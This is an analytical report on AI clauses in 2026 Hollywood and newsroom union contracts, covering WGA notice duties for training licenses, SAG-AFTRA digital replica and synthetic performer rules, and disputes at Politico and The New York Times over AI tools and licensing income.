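The 2026 agreement keeps the 2023 terms and adds the notice duty to paragraph G of Article 72. In the text that WGA (2026) published, a company must notify the Guild in writing when it grants a license for AI training that meets all of these conditions:

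- The license goes to a "non-affiliated third party".
- It provides for compensation to the company.
- It covers the use of "literary material covered by this Agreement".
- The developer will train a "public-facing commercially available GAI system".
- The purpose is "creating new outputs".

The paragraph sets no deadline and doesn't list what the notice must contain. Because the duty arises when a company "grants" a license, a studio could plausibly sign the deal first and tell the Guild afterwards, when the developer might already have the scripts. The word "license" also may not cover other arrangements. If a studio sued a developer, as the Guild wants, and accepted money to drop its claims over past training, it could argue that the settlement wasn't a license.

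The paragraph does not define "non-affiliated." The term matters for employers such as Amazon Studios and Apple Development, which are bound by the agreement and whose parent companies build AI models. Amazon Studios would have to give notice of a license to OpenAI but not of the same license to Amazon's AI division.

A cash fee plainly counts as compensation, but it is less clear whether shares in the developer or free use of its software would. The Guild could argue that anything of value is compensation. A studio could respond that Paragraph G lacks the wording used in the 2023 agreement's terms on showing television programs in cinemas, which expressly count "the fair market value of any in-kind consideration" as part of the studio's receipts.

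"Literary material" may be the most important phrase. The Guild's summary describes the duty as covering "scripts or the produced projects based on those scripts", but the contract mentions only literary material and, according to the summary, the contract's wording controls. A developer building a video generator would want finished films and episodes far more than scripts. The Guild could argue that a film contains its script, including the dialogue, so training on the film uses literary material too. The studio would reply that the first part of paragraph G refers to "motion picture development and production", and that the negotiators could easily have repeated "motion picture" in the second part. The studio seems to have the better reading of the words, though the Guild could offer testimony about what the two sides meant.

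Older scripts raise a similar problem. The new contract generally applies its terms on minimum pay and rights in material only to work commissioned on or after May 2, 2026. A studio could argue that a script from 2015 isn't "covered by this Agreement", especially as paragraph B of the same article refers to "this or any prior MBA" (the MBA, or Minimum Basic Agreement, is the full contract). The Guild could reply, with good reason, that a duty to give notice sets neither pay nor rights, and that a studio's library consists almost entirely of older scripts, so under the narrow reading the clause would apply to very little for years. Adding "any prior MBA" to paragraph G would still have been safer.

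The last two conditions concern what the developer builds. A chatbot that anyone can subscribe to is both public-facing and commercially available, while a model sold only to other studios is commercially available but arguably not public-facing. "Creating new outputs" seems meant to exclude software that only analyzes scripts, such as a plagiarism detector. A program that summarizes scripts for executives would be harder to classify, because a summary is new text.

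If every condition is met and the Guild asks, the company must meet to discuss the license, "including remuneration, if any", so writers may receive nothing. The company can also insist on a suitable confidentiality agreement, which might prevent the Guild from telling members what their scripts sold for. The contract makes payment only a topic for the meeting. The WGA's page *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reads as though the notice itself had to state a payment, because it says that companies must give written notice "including any remuneration for writers".

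Paragraph G leaves the general law on bargaining in place. The 2023 version preserved the Guild's rights under the National Labor Relations Act, including its right to request relevant information. The 2026 version also preserves the companies' rights. The Guild can therefore still request documents about a license or argue that the company must bargain over it. The company can still argue that licensing its own property is a management decision.

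### Five possible deals

The wording is easier to judge against particular deals. In each one below, the studio uses or licenses scripts written under the 2026 agreement.

| Deal | Must the studio notify the Guild? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An outside chatbot maker pays to train its public model on the scripts | Yes | The deal meets every condition |
| The studio trains its own model | No | It grants no license to a third party |
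| The studio licenses the scripts to its parent company's AI division | No | The developer is an affiliate |
| The studio lets an outside developer train on the scripts for free | No, unless it receives something else of value | The studio receives no compensation |
| An outside vendor trains a tool that only the studio's staff can use | No | The tool is not public-facing |

The Guild can also learn about the studio's own model and the internal tool by asking at meetings. Paragraph G already gave it the right to meet each company at least twice a year to discuss the company's "use and intended use" of GAI in developing and producing films and shows. But the Guild has to raise the subject of training itself, and the company can answer long after training has begun.

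The notice duty doesn't apply to a studio that trains a model to draft its own scripts, even though that model could compete directly with the writers. The 2023 terms reduce this danger, because a studio that gives the model's unpublished draft to a Guild writer must still pay her as the first writer. The terms offer much less protection if the studio can use the draft without hiring a writer, or if an outside company trains on the scripts and sells the results to producers who have no contract with the Guild.

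A studio has little reason to give away valuable scripts, so the free license is less of a gap than it looks. The studio is more likely to trade them for something other than money, which revives the dispute over what counts as compensation. The internal tool could create a problem later if the vendor wanted to sell a public version trained on the same scripts. A new license for that version would require notice, but if the original license already allowed it, the studio could argue that it had granted no new license.

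### What the Guild asked for in 2026

The Guild had wanted payment. In the March interview quoted by The A.V. Club, August said that "there has to be some payment for training and AI outputs". He compared this to residuals, which writers receive when a studio reuses their work, for example by rerunning an episode or selling it abroad. He argued that writers should likewise get a share when a studio earns money by licensing their scripts to an AI developer.

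The comparison is persuasive when a studio sells a set of scripts for a known price. It is weaker for AI outputs, because a model trained on thousands of scripts may never reproduce a recognizable piece of any one of them, and there is no obvious way to divide the money. Choosing a formula is a separate problem, but a studio could reasonably hesitate to promise a share before knowing how to calculate it.

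According to TheWrap, the demand stalled fairly quickly. The studios argued that they had not seriously developed a way to make money by licensing creative material to AI companies, and cited the collapse of Disney's $1 billion deal with OpenAI. That deal would have let people make videos of Disney characters with Sora. Even under the new clause, the deal might not have required notice, because permission to generate a character is different from permission to train on a script.

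The studios' argument explains why they saw no urgency, but it doesn't fully explain why they refused. If licensing brings in no money, promising to share the proceeds costs nothing today. The studios presumably wanted to stay free to decide later, in case a market develops. That is sensible from their side, because a percentage fixed now could make a future deal unattractive or turn out to be badly judged.

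The Guild's health plan was a more urgent problem. It had reported $122 million in losses for 2023 and 2024, according to TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval*. Television writing jobs under Guild contracts had fallen by 1,319 from 2023 to 2024. The new agreement should bring the health fund at least $321 million in additional contributions over its term, including $280 million in new money from the companies. The equivalent increase in 2017 was worth a projected $66 million. Members will pay more too, with monthly premiums starting at $75 for a single person on the main plan in 2027. They will also have to earn $53,773 a year to qualify for coverage, up from $46,759.

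The studios' main demand was a longer contract. They first asked for five years, according to Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026). On April 4, after three weeks of talks, the two sides settled on four years instead of the usual three. The AMPTP said it was working toward "long-term industry stability", in a statement quoted in Fortune's *Screenwriters union and Hollywood studios reach a surprise deal* (2026). Studios argue that an extra year without the threat of a strike will help them make more films and shows and so create more work for writers.

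In its answers to members' questions, WGA explains that the negotiators accepted a four-year contract to get the health contributions. The extra year means that the Guild probably can't reopen the AI terms until 2030. TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP* (2026) makes a similar connection, reporting that unions would want large concessions for a longer contract while AI was developing so quickly. The public evidence doesn't establish that the Guild also gave up payment for AI training in exchange for health money. No one involved appears to have said that it dropped its payment demand for a particular sum, and the lack of a licensing market may have been enough to defeat the demand.

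Critics thought the Guild should have achieved more on AI. The Ankler's *The WGA Had Three Years to Think About AI. They Didn’t* (2026) complained that the union had put off the question in 2023 and had now done so again. That seems a little harsh, since the Guild did ask for payment and the 2023 rules on AI-written scripts appeared to be working. The criticism is fairer when applied to the training terms, which require only notice, and only under certain conditions.

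Members approved the contract on April 24 by 4,282 votes to 456, or 90.38% (WGA, 2026). They voted on the whole package, so the result is weak evidence of their view of the AI clause. Before the vote, several members told The Ankler they were seriously considering voting no, but the concerns it reported were about health costs and eligibility. One showrunner called the contract "about as good a deal as we could get in the current economy".

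### Whether the Guild can enforce the notice duty

If a company fails to give notice, the Guild can probably take the matter to arbitration. The contract has a general procedure for grievances and arbitration, and Paragraph G of Article 72 contains no exception to it. The negotiators wrote an exception when they wanted one. Another new paragraph requires companies to tell producers that only people named in a writer's contract may request rewrites, and that paragraph is expressly "not subject to grievance and arbitration".

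An arbitrator could presumably order a studio to provide the notice and hold the meeting. Compensation would be harder to win because the contract sets no price for training, and the Guild would have to prove that an earlier meeting would have led to a payment. A studio that gives notice, attends the meeting and refuses to pay has complied with the clause. The Guild must also find out about the deal, but its joint audits with the actors' and directors' unions check residuals, which a training license may never generate.

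No notice has become public since the agreement took effect. The Guild's AI page, updated on November 13, 2026, lists court briefs, letters and bills the Guild has supported, but no license notice. The Guild could still have received one. Most likely, no studio has signed a qualifying deal, though studios may have made deals that don't meet the conditions.

Whether studios sign licensing deals may depend on the courts. The entertainment lawyer Jonathan Handel told TheWrap in April that the law on fair use was unsettled and that studios would avoid major deals until their lawyers were sure of their position. In September a federal appeals court rejected a fair-use defense in the ROSS Intelligence case, in which the Guild had supported the copyright owner. But the court distinguished ROSS's legal search tool from generative AI, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*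 (2026). In October the Guild backed The New York Times in its case against Microsoft and OpenAI.

If courts decide that developers may train on scripts without permission, developers will have little reason to buy licenses, and the notice clause will rarely apply. If courts require permission, studios will have valuable licenses to sell. The Guild would learn about many of the sales, but its contract would give writers no right to a share of the money before 2030.

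The Guild's eastern branch has meanwhile partnered with Cloak, whose software is meant to make scripts unreadable to most AI models but still readable to people (Phillips, 2026, *Writers Guild East Inks Deal With AI-Shielding Software Company*). Members get it free and can send protected copies to agents and possible buyers. The software won't help much against a studio that has bought the script, because the studio will normally have an unprotected copy.

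## SAG-AFTRA: consent and pay for digital copies of performers

Film actors have more control over recordings of their performances than screenwriters have over their scripts. A studio that wants a digital replica of an actor usually needs her consent and has to pay her for what the replica performs. But if the studio licenses her films to train a video generator, the contract gives her no right to refuse or to be paid. Her union, SAG-AFTRA, which has about 160,000 members, gets notice of some of these licenses on nearly the same terms as the Writers Guild.

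SAG-AFTRA bargains with the AMPTP over film and television and has separate contracts for video games and commercials. The contracts differ a good deal. Under the commercials contract, for example, advertisers need the union's consent before they train generative AI on a performer's work.

### Replicas from scans and from old footage

The 2023 film and television agreement, which followed a strike of nearly four months, has different rules for two kinds of digital replica. An "employment-based" replica is made from an actor's work on a particular film, typically by scanning her face and body from many angles. An "independently created" replica is made from other material, such as old footage, and lets a producer put an actor in a film she wasn't hired to act in.

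A producer must get an actor's consent and give at least 48 hours' notice before scanning her, according to SAG-AFTRA (2023). The actor must separately sign her consent to the use of the digital replica, and that consent requires a reasonably specific description of what the replica will do. A producer that wants to use the replica for anything outside that description must ask for her consent again.

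When a producer uses an actor's digital replica, the producer estimates in good faith how many days the performance would have taken in person and pays the actor's daily rate for each. The actor also receives residuals if the same performance in person would have earned them. Background actors have consent rights too, and a producer can't use their replicas to avoid hiring people for a crowd.

Independently created replicas also require consent, but the 2023 agreement set no minimum price for them. That suited stars, who can negotiate, better than little-known actors. Consent is not required for uses that the First Amendment protects, such as satire and biographical drama. A studio could therefore use a replica of a living actor in a film about her life without breaching the contract, although she might still have a claim under state law.

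### A day player scanned on set

A day player is an actor hired by the day, usually for a small speaking part. Suppose a day player is cast as a nurse in a hospital drama for one day at $1,300, under the agreement that took effect in July 2026. The producer wants to scan her for a later scene in which a corridor floods.

The producer must have an "articulable business reason" for the scan but doesn't automatically have to tell the performer what it is, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). She signs a description of her replica running through the flooding corridor and shouting a warning. The two-hour scan counts as part of her working day.

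The producer then generates the scene and estimates that filming her in person would have taken two days, so it owes her another $2,600, plus contributions to her benefit plans and any residuals. An estimate of one day would halve the payment, and she would find it hard to dispute because nobody booked a stage or scheduled a shoot. The union could take the matter to arbitration and compare the scene with similar ones that other productions filmed.

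Next, the editor wants to alter the nurse's filmed performance. The producer needs no further consent if the result stays within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". The 2023 wording did not stop a producer from rewriting the script after filming and then altering the performance to match. Since 2026, a script counts only if the actor received it by the last day she performed the scene. The editor could restore a scripted line that she fumbled, but would need her consent to add an unscripted confession to poisoning a patient.

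The rules on dubbing have changed more slowly. The 2023 agreement allowed a producer to make a replica speak another language without the actor's consent. The new agreement requires consent, but only for productions that start filming on or after July 1, 2027, so the hospital drama's producer could still release a Spanish version in her voice without her consent.

The producer might also skip the scan and build the replica from that day's footage. The 2023 definition of an employment-based replica described one made with the actor's participation, so a producer could have argued that the rules didn't apply. The 2026 agreement gives her the same rights with or without a scan. If another studio later makes an independently created replica of her, it must pay at least the minimum day rate and any residuals that a live performance would have earned.

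If the hospital drama's producer sells the replica, the producer stays responsible for these protections unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the rules in writing, including arbitration. The union takes a similar position on smaller-budget games. Its *Contract Bulletin A.I. for Interactive* tells members that a bankrupt company's assets "cannot be separated from the obligations" attached to them, but a buyer that never signed the contract might dispute this. The film wording is safer because the original producer remains liable, though that liability is worth little if the producer is bankrupt.

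### Video games: payment by the line

Video game performers ratified a new agreement in July 2025, after a strike of almost a year. Digital replicas pose a particular problem in games because a character can produce new dialogue while someone is playing. The consent form must therefore state whether the replica will be used for such "Real-Time Generation" and whether the performer will have to deal with material such as profanity or slurs, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*. For most uses in future games, the employer can't get consent when it first hires the performer. It has to negotiate later, when she can refuse without risking the first job.

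Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* reports that a performer receives a session fee for every 300 lines her vocal replica generates. A line is about ten words, so one fee covers roughly 3,000 words. Counting lines is more reliable than estimating how many days a scene would have taken, because someone can check the generated lines.

The employer must also send a usage report within 90 days of a game's release, listing the characters that used a replica and explaining how the employer calculated the pay. Slator reports that the union plans to use these reports to find violations. The published summary of the 2026 film agreement doesn't list a similar requirement. The nurse could spot her replica in the drama, but she couldn't see how the producer calculated two days.

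The game agreement is weaker in other respects. To be covered, a replica has to be "objectively identifiable" as the performer, including in the role of a game character, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *New SAG-AFTRA 2025 Interactive Media Agreement Approved by Members*. A studio might avoid the rules by altering a voice until nobody could recognize it. Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA’s New Video Game Agreement* (2025) explains that pay is still open to negotiation for replicas that a studio makes from nonunion material or by prompting an AI system with a performer's name.

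A studio could also undermine a strike by using replicas of the striking performers to finish a game. Game performers can therefore suspend their consent to new material during a strike. The 2026 film agreement bars the use of a replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work. Studios can presumably still make edits that never required consent.

### Training on performances

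Like the right of publicity, the replica rules generally apply only when someone is recognizable in the result, so they rarely reach training.

In its answers to members about Ethovox, a voice-AI company, SAG-AFTRA (2024) distinguishes a "foundational voice model" from a replica of one person's voice. The foundational model learns from large volumes of anonymized recordings, and its speech has no traits that would identify a particular speaker. A developer can then train it further on one person's speech to make a replica. An actor who refuses to let anyone copy her voice could still have contributed to the model behind other people's replicas.

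The 2023 film agreement appears to have placed no restriction on AI training. The union's account of it covers replicas, digital alterations and synthetic performers, and SAG-AFTRA's *2025 Commercials Contracts* (2025) describes the new advertising terms as "the first restrictions on using performers' work to train A.I. models".

The 2026 film agreement added a duty to give notice under almost the same conditions as in the writers' clause. The main difference is that the duty covers "performances in photography and/or soundtrack", according to the Association of Talent Agents.

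The performers' clause refers to "photography" and "soundtrack", which plainly include finished films, so it avoids a problem the Writers Guild may face in arguing over whether a license for finished films involves "literary material". But like the writers' clause, it has gaps for studios' own models, affiliates and internal tools.

SAG-AFTRA obtained stronger wording from advertisers in its commercials contract. Under the terms summarized by SAG-AFTRA (2025), a producer may not use performers' work to train a generative AI system, or authorize anyone else to do so, "without consent of the Union". The ban covers the advertiser's own models and outside licenses, whether the tools are private or public. It can't stop a developer that copies advertisements from the internet without asking. Advertisers may still transfer commercials to another company, but the transfer terms are meant to bind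 the new owner to the AI rules.

Advertisers may have accepted this more readily because an old commercial is worth less to them than a film library is to a studio. If the union refused consent, a studio could lose a sale worth far more than the performers' share. The union could answer that it would have little reason to block a deal that paid its members well.

Payment for training already exists in a small part of the voice business. Under the Ethovox agreement, actors consent to the use of their voices in the foundational model and receive an initial payment, then further payments for the life of the model, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *SAG-AFTRA announces agreement with AI voice company Ethovox*. Continuing payments suit training well because a model stays in use long after the recording session. But Ethovox needed willing actors to make recordings, while film studios already have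 them, and its chief executive, Cissy Jones, describes the company as owned and managed by voice actors.

An earlier agreement with Replica Studios was more controversial. Replica's chief executive, Shreyas Nivas, said in SAG-AFTRA's announcement that the company's actors had given permission to use their voices as training data. PC Gamer's *Actors union SAG-AFTRA announces ethical AI agreement with Replica* reported that some experienced voice actors felt misrepresented by the deal. Individual consent protects an actor's own voice, but actors who refuse may still have to compete with AI voices trained on those who agree.

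### "Significant additional value"

A synthetic performer is an AI-made performer that does not copy an identifiable person. The 2023 agreement required a producer to notify the union and bargain before using one. In 2026 the studios added that they do not intend to give a synthetic performer a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. The producer must show that value compared with both a live actor and a digital replica.

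Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects few productions to meet the standard. He told TheWrap, in *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, that producers usually justify synthetic performers by pointing to scenes that would be dangerous or impossible for a person. But a replica of a union member could perform those scenes too, he said, and he sees "very little distinction between the two in terms of capabilities". He also expects bargaining and any arbitration to take about a month, which a producer would have to fit around bookings for stages and crew.

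Critics within the union think the standard is too vague to hold up, according to RedShark News' *No more strikes?*. The two sides did not define "significant additional value", and the biggest uncertainty is whether saving money counts. A producer could argue that the money saved on the cast paid for better effects and so improved the film. The union would reply that the value must come from the synthetic performer, and that the studios also accepted a principle "strongly favoring human performances".

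The union probably has the better argument, but the film agreement is less clear than the commercials contract, which forbids advertisers to use synthetic performers "primarily or materially for reasons of economy". The published summary of the film agreement contains no such ban. If an arbitrator counted savings as value, Crabtree-Ireland's point about capabilities would help the studios, because cost would be one of the few remaining differences between a synthetic performer and a replica.

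Another loophole in the agreement's definition is that a character with a human voice doesn't count as synthetic. A producer might therefore hire one voice actor and generate the face and body, which would eliminate the on-camera role.

If a studio breaks these commitments, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than the wages a human would have earned. Crabtree-Ireland argues that not knowing what an arbitrator will decide deters studios. That is plausible for a studio considering its first synthetic actor, but it will be less so if early awards are small. Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, sees an advantage for both sides in settling the rules on real projects, and told TheWrap that the experience could lead to more concrete terms in the next contract.

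The 2026 agreement runs until June 30, 2030, and the union can't strike over AI before then, according to RedShark News. Members approved it with 91.42% in favor on a turnout of 19.25%, according to Martin Cid Magazine. In 2023, 78.33% voted in favor on a turnout of 38.15%. About 18% of eligible members therefore voted for the 2026 deal, compared with 30% in 2023. The low turnout may reflect contentment as easily as indifference, and members were also voting on pay and a pension merger.

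### The "Tilly tax"

The union proposed a "Tilly tax", named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood, a fee that would have made a synthetic performer cost as much as a real one, according to *Actors union is bargaining for ‘Tilly tax’ on AI film characters* (Swezey, 2026), published during the talks. The money would have gone into a fund.

The studios rejected the idea. Two studio sources told TheWrap that it was a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. Studios have long resisted writing rules for technology before it is clear how they will use it, and they resisted the writers' demand for training payments on similar grounds.

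A version of the fee already existed in advertising. Since 2025, an advertiser that uses a synthetic performer alongside at least one human on camera has had to contribute to the union's benefit plans. According to the Joint Policy Committee's *Joint Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) Regarding the 2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts* (2025), written by the advertisers' negotiators and the union, the advertiser pays one and a half session fees plus the benefit contributions due on that sum. It also pays the contributions due on the use and holding fees that a human would have received, but not those fees themselves.

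This makes a large difference. Suppose a session fee is $800 and an on-camera performer receives $10,000 for a commercial that streams for a year. The human's session fee counts toward the $10,000. The standard contribution rate is 23.5%. The example leaves out holding fees.

| Cost to the advertiser | Human performer | Synthetic performer |
|---|---|---|
| Session and use fees | $10,000 | $1,200 |
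| Benefit contributions | $2,350 | $2,632 |
| Total | $12,350 | $3,832 |

A synthetic performer costs less than a third as much as a live one, even before the advertiser saves on travel or a second day of filming. The union's claim to members that the contract "removed economic advantages for the use of synthetic performers" therefore seems too strong. A digital replica, by contrast, costs slightly more than a live performance because the performer receives one and a half session fees plus full use and holding fees.

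The contract forbids advertisers from choosing a synthetic performer mainly to save money. But an advertiser that breaks this rule only has to pay the benefit plans what a human would have earned, so it may end up no worse off than if it had hired an actor. If a commercial has no human performer on camera, the contract sets no fee, so the advertiser and the union have to negotiate one.

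## Journalists and technology workers: notice, arbitration and licensing money

Unionized journalists at Politico won an arbitration against the company over an AI clause in their contract. The dispute was about AI products that Politico launched, not about training a model on its journalists' articles. US news unions have won much less on training. Publishers normally own what their staff write, as studios own scripts, and some now license their articles to AI developers. The union at The New York Times wants a share of that licensing money, but management has refused. Le Monde in Paris reportedly gives its journalists a share under a French law that has no US equivalent.

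### Two AI products at Politico

The PEN Guild represents journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News. It belongs to the NewsGuild, a journalists' union within the Communications Workers of America (CWA). The PEN Guild's first contract, ratified in 2024, has two main AI rules, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). Politico must give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces AI tools that materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI it uses in newsgathering must also meet its ethical standards and have human oversight.

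Politico used the first disputed product, Live Summaries, to publish AI-written accounts of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate near the top of its homepage. No editor checked them. One referred to "criminal migrants", a phrase Politico's stylebook bars, and attributed political actions to the wrong people, according to NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025). The union also complained that Politico removed errors quietly instead of publishing corrections.

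The second product, Report Builder, went live in March 2025. Subscribers to Politico Pro, the company's policy service, could use it to generate reports of about 500 words on narrow subjects. The reports drew on Politico's archive and cited articles by named journalists. One report stated that *Roe v. Wade* was still the law, and others contained made-up lobbying causes for groups that didn't exist.

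Politico's main defense of Report Builder was that it sat "outside the newsroom". The company's product and engineering teams had built the tool and no editorial employee reviewed its output, so Politico argued that newsroom standards did not apply (Roush, 2025, *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*). Joe Schatz, the deputy editor-in-chief, admitted at the July 2025 hearing that some of the output did not reflect reality. "I would not publish this as an article because it's not an article," he said, in testimony quoted by MediaPost.

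This defense has some merit, because publishers sell search tools and databases whose results nobody edits, and a program that rearranges published articles arguably gathers no news. But if the defense had succeeded, Politico could have escaped the oversight rule by giving the work to another department. The reports also carried Politico's brand, so subscribers had good reason to think that its journalists vouched for them.

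On November 26, 2025, the arbitrator ruled for the union on both products. He found that Politico had not given notice, bargained or provided human oversight. He called some of Report Builder's material "erroneous and even absurd", according to Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI*. He also wrote that AI "as used in these instances" could not match the accuracy and reliability of human work, which leaves open whether a better product could.

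After the ruling, Politico's leaders told staff that they respected it and would honor the contract, but also that "we do not plan on being left behind". Ponsford (2025) printed the full statement in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*. The two sides spent months negotiating the remedy. By May 2026 Politico had agreed to close Report Builder and never to revive Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. The announcement mentions no payment to the journalists.

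### What the Politico case proves

The case shows that a union can use ordinary grievance arbitration to get an AI product withdrawn, without help from the National Labor Relations Board. If Politico had broken only the notice rule, an arbitrator might have ordered it to give notice and bargain, then let it continue using the product. The oversight rule probably strengthened the union's position, because Politico couldn't comply with it just by giving notice.

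But enforcement was slow. The union filed its first grievances in August 2024 and waited fifteen months for a ruling. Report Builder seems to have stayed available for several months after the ruling, while the parties negotiated. A company that expects a product to last only a year or two might accept the risk of losing in arbitration.

The award binds only Politico and the PEN Guild, although the union describes it as a precedent for the whole news industry. Another arbitrator may find it persuasive if the contract in dispute has similar wording, and less persuasive if that contract requires notice but no human oversight.

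The award barely addresses training. The notice rule applies when Politico introduces a tool, but if Politico licensed its archive to an AI developer, the developer's model might never enter the newsroom. The union could argue that the license might eventually lead to layoffs, but that argument would depend on what the developer built and who bought it. Politico's parent, Axel Springer, made a licensing deal with OpenAI in December 2023, before the PEN Guild ratified its contract, but the arbitration wasn't about that deal.

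A breach would also be harder to find. Politico's journalists could read the faulty summaries on their own homepage and compare them with the stylebook, but nothing comparable appears in public when a developer receives a copy of the archive.

### What other NewsGuild contracts cover

The NewsGuild has between 85 and 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions, its president, Jon Schleuss, told Axios in July (*Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*, 2026). CWA's *It's in Your Contract* gave an earlier count of 58. The growth is impressive, but a contract that bans AI layoffs counts the same as one that promises to hold meetings. The total also doesn't show how many of the contracts mention training or licensing, or how many journalists they cover. Only about one in six journalists employed at US news outlets belonged to a union in 2022, according to a Pew survey cited by the Columbia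 Journalism Review.

The clauses that NewsGuild presents as models mostly regulate what appears in the publication. Its *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI* quotes The New Republic's contract, which lets staff use generative AI as "a complementary tool in editorial work" but not as the main way to create that work. The contract also bars AI from causing layoffs, filling vacancies or reducing pay. Ziff Davis, a digital publisher, must label content that it uses AI to "create, curate, or modify" if the content runs in a publication that carries union members' bylines.

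Both clauses would help a reporter whose editor wanted to replace her with a chatbot, but neither would obviously prevent her employer from selling her articles to the chatbot's developer. The New Republic could license its archive without using AI in any editorial work, and Ziff Davis could license its articles without publishing anything it would have to label.

CWA says the staff of the podcast *Snap Judgment*, who belong to its broadcasting arm, won intellectual property rights that include protection from transfers of their work to AI models. The union doesn't quote the clause, so it is unclear whether it bans such transfers or only sets conditions on them. Bloomberg Government lists advance notice of licensing for AI training among the terms that the NewsGuild and the Writers Guild have won between them. It doesn't say which union won that term, though the Writers Guild certainly has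 one like it.

A newsroom drafting its own notice clause would need to cover more than training, because developers also pay publishers to let chatbots display or summarize current articles in their answers. Axel Springer's deal with OpenAI, for example, covered the use of its content in ChatGPT. If the clause mentioned only training, a publisher could argue that it did not apply to a license for display alone, even though a summary may compete with the original article more directly than a trained model does.

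### One tool in several newsrooms

In 2026 McClatchy, which owns the Miami Herald and The Sacramento Bee, began introducing a "content scaling agent", a tool built on Anthropic's Claude that rewrites reporters' stories for different audiences. Its journalists belong to several regional unions, and some papers have no union, so the rollout gives an unusually direct view of the difference a contract makes.

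According to CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026), the Centre Daily Times, a nonunion paper in Pennsylvania, named the original reporter on the rewritten stories and added that AI had helped produce them. At the Bee, which had ratified a contract with AI provisions in February, reporters withheld their names, and the stories ran under an editor's name. Kathy Vetter, McClatchy's chief of staff for local news, said the company would use a reporter's byline wherever a union contract didn't forbid it.

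A byline clause can keep a reporter's name off an AI rewrite, but it doesn't stop the rewrite. Ariane Lange, a Bee reporter who interviews the families of people killed in traffic, objected that her employer might feed their stories to a chatbot and publish "five key takeaways". The unions at four McClatchy papers and in Washington State have filed grievances under an older kind of clause that requires advance notice of major technological change. If they win, existing notice clauses may give some protection to newsrooms whose contracts don't mention AI.

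Managers elsewhere object to writing detailed AI rules into contracts. ProPublica's union held a one-day strike in April 2026, partly over AI. Tyson Evans, the organization's chief product and brand officer, told CJR that it was "just too soon to know exactly where these tools will end up". As in British Columbia, that uncertainty is a fair reason not to name particular software, but a weaker reason to refuse a duty to give notice, because managers can give notice without predicting what the tools will do.

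### The Times Guild's demand for a share

The NewsGuild of New York represents three bargaining units at The New York Times, two of which are in separate disputes over AI. The Times Guild, with about 1,500 editorial, advertising and support staff, is negotiating a new contract and wants payment when the company licenses its members' work for AI training. The Tech Guild, with about 700 engineers, designers, analysts, and product and project managers, already has a contract and accuses the Times of breaking it.

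The Times Guild's demand builds on a payment its members already receive. If the Times licenses an article to a publication in Brazil, the writer gets a percentage of the income, according to Isaac Aronow, a games editor on the bargaining committee. "But now if they license the entire corpus of work, we get nothing," he said in NewsGuild's *Inside AI negotiations at The New York Times*.

The argument resembles the screenwriters' comparison with residuals. Dividing the money is again difficult because an AI license may cover millions of articles, but the union could ask for an equal payment to every member instead of tracing each article's effect on a model.

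The Times's 2025 deal with Amazon reportedly brings in $20 million to $25 million a year. The union hasn't published the percentage it wants, but for illustration, if the company shared a quarter of that money equally among the 1,500 people in the unit, each would receive about $3,300 to $4,200 a year.

Marc Lacey, one of the paper's managing editors, replied that Times journalists are "among the highest paid in the industry" and that their pay already rewards their contribution to the company's success. He added that licensing income has long helped pay for the newsroom, which has gained hundreds of positions in recent years. Both points have some merit. A publisher that spends licensing money on reporting is in a sense sharing it with journalists, though none of them can enforce this. But the argument that salaries already cover reuse would apply equally to the Brazilian license, for which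 the Times pays extra.

The company is also suing OpenAI and Microsoft for training on its articles without paying. Because it owns the copyright, it can consistently demand payment from developers while telling its journalists that their ordinary salaries cover the use of their work as training data. Holding both positions is still awkward, because the company is arguing to developers that this use has a separate value.

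Aronow says that at the second bargaining session, management struck out the union's whole AI proposal and offered the Tech Guild's contract language, which creates a committee to discuss generative AI. The Times Guild already had such a committee, which Aronow co-chairs. He says that in a later counterproposal, management removed the payment terms but kept what he regards as a waiver and wording that would let the company sell work for AI training.

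That wording could leave the union worse off than having no clause on AI licensing. Without one, the union can still argue that the Times must bargain over payment, but if the contract expressly allows the sales, the Times could plausibly claim that the union had waived its right to bargain over payment, even under the strict "clear and unmistakable" test for waivers.

The two sides are closer on other matters. Lacey says that management has agreed not to make digital replicas of employees without permission, and CJR reports that management also made proposals to address concerns about AI in performance reviews. Jim Luttrell, who chairs the Times Guild, says in *New York Times accused of deploying AI surveillance on tech staff* (Flood, 2026) that management agrees on what the protections should be but won't put them in a contract. The company's editorial principles require human review of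 generative AI, but a company can rewrite its principles at any time. A union generally can't take a breach of them to arbitration unless the contract incorporates them, as Politico's did.

The Times blames the union for the delay. A spokesperson said in May that the Guild had gone 225 days without responding to the company's wage proposals. In mid-September the contract was still unsettled, and members planned to protest over AI and health costs outside the paper's 175th anniversary gala (Katz, 2026, *New York Times Staffers Protest 175th Anniversary Gala*).

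### Le Monde and French law

French journalists have a better legal position. A 2019 law implementing a European copyright directive gave press publishers a "neighbouring right", which is related to copyright and lets them demand payment when online services reuse their articles. The law also entitles journalists and other contributors to an "appropriate and equitable" share of the money.

The law leaves the percentage to a company agreement between management and unions. If they can't agree, either side can take the matter to a commission. Publishers must tell journalists at least once a year how they calculated the payments. A French union therefore bargains over the size of the share, while the Times Guild still has to secure a share for its members in the first place.

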